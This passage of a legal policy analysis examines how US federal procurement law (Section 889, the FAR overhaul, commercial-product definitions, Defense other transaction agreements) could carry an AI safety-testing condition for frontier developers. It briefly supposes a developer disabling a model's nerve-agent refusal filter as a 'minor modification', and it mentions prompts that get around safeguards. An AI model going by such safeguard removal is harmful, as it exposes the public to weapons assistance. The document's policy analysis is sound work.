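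Congress gave the Council little time by writing both effective dates into the act. The Council issued interim rules that took effect before it had considered public comments. It published the Part A rule on the day the ban began, explaining that one year had been too short for the usual process. Both rules required contracting officers to add the clause to existing indefinite-delivery contracts before placing new orders, so the ban applied to long-running contracts before they came up for renewal.

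Until August 2022, the act also let the head of an agency grant a one-time waiver from Part B if the supplier disclosed where it used the equipment and gave a plan for removing it. Except in emergencies, the agency first had to consult the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and it had to notify Congress afterward. The Director can separately grant waivers that have no expiration date. The Council expected agencies in a hurry to choose another supplier. That would be harder with frontier AI if only one or two models could do the job, so a safety law would probably need a workable waiver.

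### The $12 billion estimate

The FAR Council estimated that Part B would cost the public at least $12 billion in its first year and $2.4 billion in each later year. Most of the total comes from one assumption about paperwork, which would weaken the case of opponents who cite these figures against an AI safety clause.

The Council assumed that 102,792 contractors would each win an average of 378 contracts or orders a year and complete the new statement for each one. At three hours per statement and $94.76 an hour, this comes to about $11 billion. The Council also assumed that officials would take as long to review the statements as companies took to write them, which would cost the government another $11 billion. A year earlier, it had estimated that the corresponding statement for Part A would take about six minutes on average.

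The estimate also left out potentially large costs. The Council had no reliable data on what companies would spend to search their systems for covered equipment, remove it and replace it. It acknowledged "substantial uncertainty" and said the estimate could very likely rise.

The paperwork was easier to reduce than the duty itself. In 2020 the Council was already preparing to let companies make the statement once a year. In June 2026 it estimated that paperwork for the merged security rules would take 213,987 hours a year (*Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001*, Federal Register, 2026). The 2020 calculation implied more than 116 million hours for the Part B statement alone. The methods and duties differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that providing the same certificate with every order can take far more time than providing it once.

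This helps the case for an AI safety condition, because there are only a few frontier developers and each could file one statement per model for all agencies to use. The main expense would then be testing, which the leading developers already do to some extent.

### The 2026 revision

Both Section 889 rules were still interim in June 2026, when the FAR Council proposed to revise them as part of the overhaul. The Federal Register's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation Overhaul* (2026) describes the result as a single "do not buy" list in FAR Part 40. The proposal would combine seven clauses into one, FAR 52.240-3, and five of the provisions requesting statements from sellers into a single provision, FAR 52.240-2.

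According to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework* (2026), submitting an offer would count as a company's statement that it complies, unless it disclosed a problem. The company would have to make a reasonable inquiry using information it already had, but would not need an audit. Companies would have 72 hours to report a problem they discovered later, up from one business day under the 2019 rule.

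The proposal would also settle some long-open questions about wording. Equipment would count as "produced" by a banned company if the company manufactured, designed or developed it, or licensed the intellectual property in it. "Critical technology" would mean technology without which a system can't adequately function, whereas the current definition refers to categories in export control law. None of commercial sales, maintenance, testing, warranty services or employees' personal equipment would by itself count as "use".

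An AI safety law would raise similar questions. A developer might release several versions of a model in a year, and a ban on untested models would have to specify which changes require new tests. If Congress left that decision to the FAR Council, sellers could spend years working under an interim rule.

The merged clause would apply to commercial products, commercial services and COTS items. It would also flow down to subcontracts for all of them, except for Part B's ban on use and a duty to check for new exclusion orders every quarter, which would apply only to the prime contractor. A ban on models from developers without a safety framework could be added to this clause as a paragraph, and would then reach commercial subcontractors as well.

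The Defense Department has its own version of Part A. Its class deviation, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), combines that version in the DFARS with an older telecommunications ban from the fiscal 2018 act. So even a statute that covers every agency can end up in more than one set of clauses.

### Other bans, and a duty on the agency

The other restrictions variously govern what an agency buys, what it uses or what its contractors use, which affects how far they reach outside the FAR. None of the statutes appears to name other transaction agreements, so the last column of the table gives the most natural reading of each text rather than a settled answer.

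| Restriction | Legal hook | Commercial and COTS reach | Flow-down | Other transaction agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889, Part A | Fiscal 2019 act: agencies may not "procure or obtain" | Yes, by written determination | Yes | Probably covered, because "obtain" is broader than buying under a contract |
| Section 889, Part B | Fiscal 2019 act: agencies may not "enter into a contract" with a user | Yes, by written determination | No | Unclear, because "contract" may mean only procurement contracts |
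| Kaspersky ban | Section 1634 of the fiscal 2018 act: agencies may not use the products | Yes | Yes | Covered, because the ban is on use |
| TikTok ban | No TikTok on Government Devices Act (2022): agencies must remove the app from their technology | Yes | Yes | Covers agency devices; unclear for a supplier's devices |
| Supply-chain exclusion orders | FASCSA (2018): orders exclude sources or remove products | Yes | Yes, except quarterly checks | Removal orders can cover any agency system; exclusions concern procurement |
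| Section 5949 semiconductor ban | Fiscal 2023 act: agencies may not "procure or obtain" | Products, yes; services, partly | Yes, as proposed | Probably covered where the ban is on obtaining |
| Section 508 accessibility | Rehabilitation Act: duty on agencies that develop, buy, maintain or use technology | Yes | No | Probably covered, except national security systems |

In the Federal Register's *FAC 2019-06* (2019), the FAR Council adopted a 2018 interim rule without changes, making permanent the ban on products from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian maker of antivirus software. Because Congress banned using the software and not just buying it, an agency can't avoid the law by choosing a different kind of agreement, or even by accepting the software for free. A testing law written the same way would cover the Defense Department's prototype agreements.

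Exclusion orders under FASCSA use a clause that stays in the contract while the government adds suppliers to the list. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) distinguishes orders issued through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, from exclusions that a single agency makes under 41 U.S.C. 4713. The Defense Department used the single-agency power against Anthropic.

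A standing clause would suit AI because the models change so often. Congress could require agencies to buy only from listed developers, and officials could update the list without amending thousands of contracts. But whoever controlled the list would have considerable power over the developers, and the Anthropic dispute shows that officials may use that power against a company that insists on its own safety limits.

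Section 5949 of the fiscal 2023 act bans certain products containing semiconductors from three Chinese chipmakers, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC (Inside Government Contracts, *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition*, 2026). The FAR Council proposed its rule in February 2026, more than three years after the act became law. The ban takes effect on 23 December 2027.

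The semiconductor ban also has two parts, one for electronic products and services that include the chips and one for products used in critical systems. Congress made it narrower than Section 889. Mondaq's *US Government Procurement Semiconductor Prohibition Regulation Open for Comments* says the chips must have some connection to what the contractor delivers, so a company may still use them elsewhere in its business. Even so, the FAR Council expects the rule to cost more than $1 billion over ten years, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products*.

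Mondaq reports that the proposed rule covers every kind of acquisition except commercial services, but PolicyRisk reports that it also covers commercial information technology and telecommunications services. Both could be right if the rule exempts only commercial services other than those two kinds. The difference matters for AI because an agency that pays for access to a model on someone else's computers is probably buying a commercial information technology service. PolicyRisk also reports an exception until December 2028 for commercial products and services that have no alternative.

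Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, by contrast, puts the duty on the agency rather than the seller. Agencies must make their technology accessible to people with disabilities. If no commercial product fully meets the accessibility standards, the agency may buy the one that best meets them and also meets its needs. It can also claim an exception if compliance would be an undue burden. Sellers commonly publish accessibility reports on their products because agencies ask for them when comparing offers.

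A safety law could copy this approach by requiring agencies to buy the suitable model that best meets a testing standard. No developer would have to sign a special clause, and agencies would still have a supplier if every model fell short. But developers would have only a weak incentive to improve if they all did badly, because one of them would still get the sale. The exception for national security systems would also be a serious gap in an AI law, since some of the most sensitive uses of frontier models are on those systems.

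### Acting by executive order

A President can put a condition into contracts without a new statute, and the inapplicability list doesn't block it. Presidents usually rely on 40 U.S.C. 121, part of a 1949 law meant to give the government an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. That section lets them prescribe policies they consider necessary to carry out the law.

This route is fast. On 9 September 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14042, which led to a COVID-19 vaccine requirement for many contractors' employees. The FAR Council gave agencies a model deviation clause three weeks later. By early December, a federal court in Georgia had blocked the requirement nationwide.

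Three federal appeals courts then ruled that the order was probably unlawful, although they limited the injunctions to the parties that had sued. In *Kentucky v. Biden* (2023), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that the 1949 law lets the President make the government's own purchasing more efficient, but not manage the health of contractors' employees to make their workforces more efficient. The Eleventh and Fifth Circuits, in *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022) and *Louisiana v. Biden* (2022), also thought that such a broad power needed clearer authorization from Congress.

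The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *Mayes v. Biden* (2023), finding a close enough connection between the vaccine requirement and efficient contracting. It later vacated the decision because President Biden had ended the requirement. Courts have also split over his order setting a $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Tenth Circuit upheld it in 2024 and the Fifth in 2025, but the Ninth ruled against it. The Supreme Court has not decided how far the power extends.

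The result for an AI safety order would probably depend on how closely its condition related to the purchase. If the order required developers to test the models that agencies use, the government could argue that an unreliable or dangerous model is a bad purchase. An order requiring a developer to test every model it builds, including those it doesn't sell to the government, would look more like the vaccine requirement. The White House could strengthen its case by explaining how a failure elsewhere in the company would disrupt the government's service.

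President Trump used the same route in March 2026, when he signed *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors*, which led to the clause on diversity programs now on the FAR's commercial list. Contractors must agree not to carry out diversity activities that discriminate by race or ethnicity, and must pass the clause on to subcontractors. They also acknowledge that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This makes it easier to sue them under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

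The clause is easier to defend in court than the vaccine requirement was, because federal law already bans much racial discrimination by employers. No general federal law requires AI developers to test their models, so a safety order would have less support in existing law. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order from July 2025, does set a precedent for AI, because it called for contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality in large language models. A later President could use the same kind of order to require safety testing.

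### The AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress put AI security requirements into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Three of its sections cover subjects similar to those a safety clause would cover, and they apply to commercial purchases in different ways.

Section 1512 requires the Defense Department to adopt a policy for the cybersecurity and governance of the AI it uses. The policy has to address threats such as tampering with a model, stealing it or writing prompts that get around its safeguards. The department must protect the commercial models it uses, but the section puts no duty directly on the seller. The department still needs a contract term to require anything of a developer.

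Section 1513 goes further by requiring a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI that the department acquires, including protections for model weights and against insider threats at the developer. The department must then amend the DFARS, or take similar action, so that its AI contractors follow the standards. The section prioritizes the most capable systems, so it is clearly meant to cover frontier developers. It is probably the closest Congress has come to setting a condition on how those developers run their companies, although it covers security rather than testing for dangerous abilities.

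Section 1513 is worded broadly enough to cover commercial purchases, because it applies to AI the department acquires, whether or not the developer also sells it to the public. But the section doesn't appear to refer to 10 U.S.C. 3452, the statute on defense purchases of commercial products. Without that reference, the Secretary of Defense may add the resulting clause to the list for commercial contracts but doesn't have to. If the clause stays off the list, section 1513 could bind companies that build custom AI for the department but not the developers of the models it was meant to protect.

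Subcontracts are a bigger problem. Even if the department lists the clause, it probably couldn't extend the clause to a developer whose model a contractor uses through an ordinary company account, unless Congress adds that reference. The instruction to take "similar action" may also let the department write the standards into its prototype agreements.

Section 1532 is a ban like the one on Kaspersky. It directs the department to keep its systems free of AI developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer and certain other foreign developers, and to stop contractors from using that AI in their work for the department. The rule for the department's own systems covers commercial AI no matter how the department obtained it. The rule for contractors is narrower than Part B of Section 889, because a company may still use DeepSeek in work for other customers.

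## Does a model built for government still count as a commercial product?

Anthropic says it "custom built" Claude Gov for national security customers, and OpenAI and xAI have advertised custom models for the same market. Whether these models still count as commercial products affects which clauses an agency may add and which laws cover the purchase, including the hypothetical Model Testing Act.

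### The tests in the definitions

The definitions in FAR 2.101 closely follow the statutory ones in the U.S. Code's *Title 41*. Older cases use the single term "commercial item", which Congress split into commercial products and commercial services starting in 2020. The FAR Council said in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Revision of Definition of Commercial Item* (2021) that the split neither expanded nor shrank what agencies can buy under Part 12.

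A product can qualify as commercial in six ways:

1. It is of a type that the public or private organizations customarily use for nongovernmental purposes, and the seller has sold, leased or licensed it to the public, or offered to.
2. It evolved from such a product through advances in technology or performance, and will reach the commercial market in time for delivery to the government.
3. It would meet one of the tests above except for modifications, which must be either of a type customarily available in the commercial market or minor changes made to meet federal requirements.
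4. It is a combination of qualifying products that companies customarily sell together.
5. It already qualifies, and one part of a company transfers it to another.
6. It is an existing product that the company developed entirely at private expense and has sold competitively, in substantial quantities, to several state and local governments or several foreign governments.

The words "of a type" mean that private buyers don't have to use the identical product. RTX, a large defense contractor, argues that a military version with a slightly different design should count as commercial if it is similar to something on the market, a reading that would benefit RTX. But the definition also requires that the product "has been sold" or offered to the public, which seems to refer to the product itself. On this narrower reading, a version that only governments can buy has to qualify some other way, usually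 as a modified product.

A modification made for the government is minor if it doesn't significantly alter the product's nongovernmental function or essential physical characteristics. Officials also consider the value and size of the change compared with the final product, though no percentage is conclusive. A model has almost no physical characteristics, so its function matters most.

Under this test, it doesn't matter whether a change makes the product more dangerous. Suppose a developer turns off the filter that stops a model from answering questions about nerve agents. The change costs almost nothing, and the model still drafts memos as well as before. It could be a minor modification under the FAR even though it removes one of the model's main safeguards.

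COTS status is much harder to keep because the product must meet the first test on the list and cannot be modified.

### Is access to a model a product or a service?

An agency that licenses a model and installs it on its own computers is buying a product. But agencies more often pay for access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers, and the definitions don't mention this arrangement. The FAR's definition of commercial computer software doesn't settle whether such access is a commercial product or a commercial service, because it covers software that is either one.

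Access looks more like a service when an agency pays for it by usage. A September 2026 proposal on contract types describes cloud computing as a metered, usage-based service, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAR Council Seeks Comments on FAR Parts 16, 17, 35 Overhaul* (2026). A fixed number of software licenses for employees is harder to classify, since the agency may see it as ordinary software hosted elsewhere.

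A service that supports a commercial product, such as installation or training, can be commercial if the company provides similar services to the public on similar terms. A stand-alone service must be of a type that companies sell competitively and in substantial quantities, at established catalog or market prices for specific tasks or outcomes, and under standard commercial terms. Access to a public model should generally qualify because developers publish their prices and terms, although a subscription is for access rather than a specific outcome.

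Calling access to a model a service rules out commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) status, which only products can have. When the FAR Council revised the definitions, two commenters asked it to let services count as COTS items, but it refused because Congress had not changed that part of the law.

Customized models are also affected, because the definition of a commercial service has no test for modifications. A stand-alone service built around an adapted model qualifies only if the service itself is of a type that companies sell widely. The same model could therefore qualify as a modified product if the agency installed it but fail as a service if the developer hosted it. The developer might respond that the model is a commercial product and that the hosting merely supports it.

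### Four government versions

The table shows how the tests apply to four versions of a model. Developers disclose little about how their government versions differ from the public ones, so the answers depend on facts that a contracting officer would have to ask for.

| Version | COTS item? | Commercial? | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model in a government cloud | Only if access counts as a product and nothing has changed | Almost certainly | Whether the public can buy the same model |
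| Same model with different refusal behavior | No | Probably | Whether private customers can get similar changes |
| Model fine-tuned on government data | No | Probably | Whether the developer sells similar tuning to businesses |
| Model trained for classified work | No | Doubtful | How much of it is new, and who else can buy it |

The public model in a government cloud is the easiest case. When Anthropic announced its defense prototype agreement, it listed "accredited" versions of Claude for Enterprise, its business product, separately from Claude Gov. Accreditation concerns the security of the system that runs the model and doesn't by itself change what the model can do. Banks and hospitals also pay for separate or more secure hosting, so such changes are common in the private market.

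It is less clear whether a model still counts as commercial when the seller changes what it refuses to do. Anthropic said in June 2025 that Claude Gov refuses less often when it works with classified information. That difference alone would disqualify the model as COTS, so it would have to qualify as a modified product to remain commercial. Some cloud providers let approved business customers relax the content filters on models, so a seller could argue that reducing refusals is a type of change customarily available in the market.

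A skeptical contracting officer could reply that no private customer needs help with classified documents. At least one agency's purchasing guidance would support that officer, because it requires the seller to prove that a modification is customary and doesn't count changes made for government-specific requirements. The seller could still argue that the change is minor, which seems plausible if the model otherwise works like the public version.

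Anthropic's plans under the prototype agreement included models fine-tuned on Defense Department data. Developers also sell fine-tuning to businesses, which supply their own data. If a developer fine-tuned a model on farm loan records for the Agriculture Department, the model would be unique, but the type of modification would be customary.

The definition of a commercial product leaves out goods such as paint and castings that a manufacturer makes to government specifications, even if it customarily works to its customers' specifications. The Section 809 Panel, an independent panel that Congress created, makes this point in its *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018). Fine-tuning is different because the developer starts with a product that is already commercial. An entirely new model built to an agency's specifications would be closer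 to a custom casting.

A model trained for classified work is the hardest case. Suppose a developer trains one largely on intelligence reports and sells it only to US intelligence agencies. ACC's *Commercial Items* (2024), training slides from the Association of Corporate Counsel, gives new versions of software programs as examples of evolved products, so an agency could order a developer's next public release before it came out. The classified model can't qualify as an evolved product because the public will never be able to buy it.

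The developer could still argue that the model is a public one with minor modifications. If the base model cost $500 million to build and the classified training cost $5 million, the modification is only 1 percent by value. That would help the developer but wouldn't settle the question if the training had turned a general assistant into a system for choosing military targets. If the developer had instead trained the model from scratch, there would be no commercial product to modify.

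Sales to several allied governments could also make a classified model commercial, but only if the developer had paid for all of the model's development. A Defense Department prototype agreement that funded some of that work would probably rule this out.

Anthropic's phrase "custom built" could describe any of the last three versions in the table, so it doesn't show whether Claude Gov is commercial. A listing in GSA's catalog wouldn't settle the question for any government version either, because the agency guidance on customary modifications says a listing is not enough by itself.

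Because of these distinctions, a safety clause that exempted commercial purchases might cover a classified model that a few hundred analysts use but miss the public version on thousands of other government computers. It could also discourage developers from making changes that would make a model safer for one agency but less commercial.

### Defense approvals and earlier decisions

The Defense Department's rules are in the Department of War's *Class Deviation*, in force since February 2026. A contracting officer who uses Part 12 for a purchase above the simplified acquisition threshold must normally determine in writing that the product or service meets the definition of a commercial product or service. An official one level above the officer must approve the determination if it relies on modifications, on a combination of products, or on an offer to the public that hasn't yet led to a sale,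 or if it covers stand-alone commercial services.

Most government versions of frontier models would need this approval, as would ordinary hosted access if the contracting officer treated it as a stand-alone service. The check isn't demanding, because the approval may come from the officer's immediate supervisor. The officer can ask the Defense Contract Management Agency, which has a group that specializes in these decisions, to give advice or make the determination.

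Once the department has treated something as commercial, that decision is hard to reverse. Officers must search a department-wide database before making a determination, and must upload new determinations within 30 days of awarding the contract. Under 10 U.S.C. 3456, the department's earlier purchase of the same item through Part 12 generally counts as a determination that the item is commercial. An officer who disagrees must ask the head of the contracting activity to review that determination. Within 30 days, that official must either confirm the earlier approach or explain in writing why it was wrong or no longer appropriate.

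A contracting officer may rely on an earlier finding that an item is not commercial, but doesn't have to. Such a finding therefore has less force than a finding that the item is commercial, so over time the rules favor commercial treatment.

What counts as the same item is less clear when developers replace their models every few months. The rules call for a part number or national stock number, which suits spare parts better than AI models. If the database entry said only "Claude Gov", an officer might apply the determination to a later version trained very differently. If the determination named a specific version, officers would have more room to make a new decision about later ones.

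### Treating a product as commercial when it isn't

The department often doesn't have to decide whether a model meets the definition. Under 10 U.S.C. 3457, contracting officers may treat anything they buy from a nontraditional defense contractor as commercial. A nontraditional contractor is, roughly, a company that has not held a defense contract subject to the full cost accounting standards in the past year. The officer has to document the decision but doesn't need a determination that the product is commercial.

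The contracting officer must treat a nontraditional business unit's services as commercial to the extent that the unit uses the same pool of employees as for its commercial customers and prices the work similarly. This could cover a developer whose regular engineers adapt a model for the department.

Many AI developers can probably use this rule, possibly for years. Commercial contracts are exempt from the cost accounting standards, so a developer that sells to the department only through such contracts doesn't lose its nontraditional status. Even a traditional defense contractor can benefit if one of its business segments qualifies.

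The department also buys through commercial solutions openings, which are general invitations to propose innovative products or services. Under the rules that implement 10 U.S.C. 3458, contracting officers must treat whatever they buy this way as commercial. "Innovative" includes a new use of existing technology, and the purchase can include research and development. The department could therefore pay a developer to build a model for classified work and still treat the purchase as commercial.

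These awards must be fixed-price contracts. A contract above $100 million also needs approval from the senior procurement executive and notification to Congress. Both checks depend on the contract's value, so a $20 million contract for a model with dangerous abilities wouldn't trigger them.

A third rule, 41 U.S.C. 1903, lets agencies, including those outside the Defense Department, treat a product as commercial if it will help defend against or recover from a cyber, nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack. An agency could buy a model trained to find software vulnerabilities or identify new pathogens under this rule, and those abilities are among the ones that most worry supporters of safety testing.

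This treatment brings in the procedures of Part 12, including its limits on extra clauses, but not necessarily every exemption from the law. The department's guidance on nontraditional contractors says that using commercial procedures "does not mean the item is commercial", and the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2022) included nearly the same warning in an earlier proposal. If a testing law covered only noncommercial purchases, someone could argue that it still applied to a product the department merely treated as commercial. But contracting officers would probably use the usual commercial clauses unless a statute or regulation told them otherwise.

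Unlike an ordinary commercial determination, a purchase under these rules also doesn't create a lasting presumption that the product is commercial. The next contracting officer can therefore reconsider the question, at least in principle.

### The C-130J and the limits of a commercial label

The best-known dispute about stretching commercial status concerned Lockheed Martin's C-130J, a military transport aircraft. The Air Force began buying it as a commercial item in the 1990s, when the company also planned a civilian version. The civilian version had not found a market by 2004, when the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the commercial approach was unjustified. A major concern was that this approach had limited the government's access to information about the company's costs.

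After criticism from Senator John McCain, the Air Force agreed in 2005 to convert the contract to ordinary military terms. Congress then restricted the department's power to buy major weapon systems as commercial items, and those purchases still have separate rules. The inspector general similarly criticized a plan to lease refueling tankers from Boeing, although that deal collapsed mainly because of a corruption scandal.

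Auditors and a senator, rather than a competitor, forced the change to the C-130J contract, and it took about a decade. An overly broad use of the commercial label for an AI model might last even longer. Other developers have little reason to challenge the flexible rules because they benefit from them too, and outsiders can't easily see how a classified model differs from the public one. The C-130J dispute was also mainly about price and oversight of costs, so it is weak evidence that officials would intervene over a model's safety.

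### *Palantir* and the duty to consider commercial products

An agency that wanted stronger safety terms might try to avoid the commercial rules by ordering a custom model. *Palantir USG v. United States* (2018) limits that option. The Army planned to hire a contractor to develop a new version of its intelligence analysis system. Palantir, which already sold software for this kind of work, argued that the Army had not properly considered existing commercial products.

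GAO denied Palantir's protest in 2016, but the Court of Federal Claims ruled for the company later that year and stopped the Army from making an award under the solicitation it had protested. The Federal Circuit affirmed the decision in September 2018. The Army's market research had focused mainly on whether companies could do the development work, but the 1994 streamlining act also required the Army to use its research to determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs.

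The duty is now in 10 U.S.C. 3453, and civilian agencies have a similar one in 41 U.S.C. 3307. An agency must consider whether a commercial product would work as it is, whether the seller could modify it, and whether the agency could reasonably change its own requirements. The court didn't order the Army to buy Palantir's software. The Army later held a competition between Palantir and Raytheon and chose Palantir's system in 2019.

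The September 2026 proposal for Part 12 would emphasize this duty. It would rename the relevant section "Requirements" and rephrase its policy statements as directives, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The defense deviation already requires a written determination before an officer can sign a contract for certain noncommercial services, including knowledge-based services, if the contract exceeds the simplified acquisition threshold. A senior official must make that determination if the contract is worth more than $10 million.

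A developer with a suitable public model could therefore protest if an agency ordered a custom one just to impose safety clauses. The agency would be in a stronger position if it made safety a requirement for the model itself, for example by requiring evidence that the model could resist attempts to extract instructions for making weapons. It would still have to consider whether an existing product could meet that requirement, or could do so if the requirement were reasonably modified.

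## When may the Defense Department use an other transaction agreement instead of a contract?

If the Defense Department buys a model through an other transaction agreement, it doesn't have to decide whether the model is a commercial product. The statutes that allow these agreements set their own conditions, but a frontier developer can easily meet them. A successful pilot can then lead to a much larger award without a new competition.

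### Research and prototype agreements

The authorization act for fiscal 1990 and 1991 let the Defense Department use other transactions for research, and the act for fiscal 1994 let it use them for prototypes too, according to the Court of Federal Claims in *Telesto Group, LLC v. United States* (Hertling, 2025).

The research authority, 10 U.S.C. 4021, covers basic, applied and advanced research. For example, the department could use it to pay a developer to study how models fail under attack. Companies have traditionally been expected to share the cost of these agreements. Research agreements are a poor way to buy a model for everyday use, because the rule that allows production without a new competition is in the prototype statute, 10 U.S.C. 4022.

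The statutory text in PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects* requires a prototype project to be directly relevant to making the department's personnel more effective in their mission, or to improving systems it uses or plans to acquire. Until 2022 the statute referred to military personnel. It now includes the department's civilian employees, so an AI assistant for payroll clerks could qualify.

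The legal meaning of "prototype" is much wider than the first version of a new machine. Since 2022 the definition has expressly included "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", along with proofs of concept and agile software development. A pilot of an existing model can therefore be a prototype project even if the developer doesn't change the model. The same version could be a commercial product when the Agriculture Department orders it and the subject of a prototype project when the Army tries it on maintenance records.

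The department still needs something to try out. If it bought half a million subscriptions for employees who already used the assistant, it would have trouble calling the purchase a pilot and would need a follow-on production award or an ordinary contract instead.

### How a frontier developer qualifies

A prototype agreement has to meet one of four conditions:

- A nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent.
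- All the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Most frontier developers probably still count as nontraditional contractors, so they can qualify under the first condition. HigherGov lists OpenAI's prototype agreement as having significant nontraditional participation and no funding from outside the government, so OpenAI apparently didn't have to share the cost.

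The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act should help developers keep this status as their defense business grows. It raises the threshold for full coverage under the cost accounting standards from $50 million to $100 million, according to HKA's *Government Contracts*.

A traditional defense contractor can also qualify by giving a frontier developer a significant part of the project. The developer may then never sign an agreement with the government, so a safety term would reach it only if the contractor included the term in its own agreement with the developer.

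Larger agreements need approval from more senior officials:

| Agreement and expected cost, including options | Who approves it | What the official must find | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, above $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | It meets one of the four conditions, and using this authority is essential to the project's success | None |
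| Prototype, above $500 million | Senior procurement executive | It meets one of the four conditions, and using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, above $100 million | A service acquisition executive, one of two under secretaries, or the director of one of three defense agencies | The prototype met one of the conditions, the award will meet the follow-on rules, and using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives | When the department uses the authority |

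The directors of those three agencies, which include the Defense Innovation Unit, also approve their own large prototypes. In December 2024, Congress moved approval of the other prototypes in the table to less senior officials.

If the department expected to spend the full $200 million on each of its 2025 frontier AI agreements, the head of the contracting activity had to approve them. None of the required findings concerns the model's safety.

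### From a pilot to department-wide use

The department can award follow-on production to participants in a prototype project without a new competition if it used competitive procedures to choose them and they completed the project successfully. Since December 2024 the statute has defined follow-on production as work to produce, sustain or otherwise implement a prototype's results "for continued or expanded use". This definition fits software, which the department can extend to more users without manufacturing anything.

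HigherGov lists OpenAI's agreement as competitively awarded, so it seems to meet the first requirement. An official told DefenseScoop that the company would "prototype agentic workflows", in which AI carries out several steps of a task with little supervision. OpenAI's spokesperson said the applications were still undecided but could include all the company's services.

Suppose one application is a general assistant, and the department decides after a year that the pilot succeeded. It could then buy the assistant from OpenAI for its whole workforce without inviting offers from Google or xAI. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering who wrote the department's memorandum against Anthropic, is one of the officials who could approve the award if it exceeded $100 million. The four conditions on participation don't apply to production awards, so OpenAI would remain eligible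 even if it had become a traditional contractor.

The department can make the production award through either a procurement contract or an other transaction agreement. If it signs a contract, the FAR applies again, so a safety clause in the FAR could cover department-wide use of a model even though it didn't cover the pilot. Officials who disliked the clause could avoid it by using an other transaction agreement again.

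The statute doesn't define "successfully completed", so the department could impose a safety condition without new legislation by making a safety evaluation one of the prototype agreement's criteria for success. A developer that failed the evaluation would lose its chance at a noncompetitive production award, which may be worth far more than the pilot. But the department would have to want this condition, and could later relax it if it needed the model badly enough.

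There is little public information on whether any of the 2025 agreements has reached production. The extension of OpenAI's prototype to June 2027 suggests that the department didn't consider the work complete. The prototype's database entry doesn't show whether the department has made a production award, because that award could have its own number and entry. The classified-network deals of February 2026 could be follow-on awards, new prototypes or ordinary contracts.

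### Changes in and after the fiscal 2026 act

The fiscal 2026 act barely changed section 4022 itself. PolicyRisk lists only one amendment for 2025, which corrected the spelling of "Under Secretary", and its copy of the section, last updated on 23 September 2026, shows no later amendments.

Congress made bigger changes to related authorities. GovWin IQ's *Acquisition Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* reports that the department can now give follow-on production contracts to companies it chose through commercial solutions openings, which gives purchases made by contract a similar path from trial to production. The act also removes some compliance requirements for nontraditional contractors and expands a separate authority to buy items for experiments.

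According to ExecutiveGov, the FAR Council's September 2026 proposal for Part 35, which covers research contracts, would explain when agencies may use other transaction authority alongside ordinary research solicitations. This could make contracting officers more familiar with the option, but only Congress can change the conditions in section 4022.

### What the Government Accountability Office will review

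The best-known case enforcing these conditions is GAO's decision in *Oracle America* (B-416061, 2018). After a prototype project for the US Transportation Command, the Army gave REAN Cloud, a small company, a production agreement to move defense systems to commercial cloud services. Its ceiling was initially $950 million, but the department soon cut it to $65 million and limited the work to the Transportation Command. Oracle protested that the Army should have held a competition.

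GAO sustained the protest for two reasons. The prototype agreement lacked a provision for follow-on production, which the statute then required. REAN Cloud also hadn't completed the prototype project, because the Army had added work that was still unfinished. GAO recommended that the Army terminate the production agreement.

Congress has since weakened the first of these grounds. A 2022 amendment allows a production award even if the original request for proposals didn't mention one, and a 2024 amendment lets the department make production awards separately from the prototype agreement. The requirement to complete the prototype remains.

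That requirement may be hard to apply to AI because developers replace their models often. If the department tests one model for a year and then wants the developer's next one for general use, a competitor could argue that nobody has completed a prototype of the new model. The department would probably answer that the project tested a way of working, such as using AI to process maintenance requests, and that the new model continues it. That answer is more convincing if the prototype agreement described the project that way from the start.

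GAO reviews only whether an agency may use an other transaction agreement, according to Prairie and Clark (2025), in *Measuring The Scope Of COFC's Telesto Bid Protest Ruling*. It won't consider whether the department evaluated proposals fairly or chose the right company. A rival could therefore argue to GAO that a large purchase of subscriptions was not really a follow-on to a prototype, but GAO wouldn't consider a complaint that the department had ignored the results of a safety test.

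### The split in the Court of Federal Claims

The Court of Federal Claims can hear complaints about violations of law "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". Judges disagree about when an other transaction agreement is closely enough connected to a procurement for the court to hear a protest.

In 2019 the court dismissed a protest by SpaceX over agreements to develop rockets and sent the case to a federal district court in California. Jones Day (2019) explains that the government planned a separate competition for later launches, and that companies without development agreements could also enter it.

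Later judges were more willing to hear protests. In 2022 the U.S. Court of Federal Claims accepted a case about helicopter power units because the agreement was part of how the Army decided what to buy, according to PubKGroup. In 2024 it heard one about a follow-on award for forklifts. In February 2025 a judge wrote in an opinion on Raytheon's protest over a missile interceptor that the court was "the de facto forum" for such disputes.

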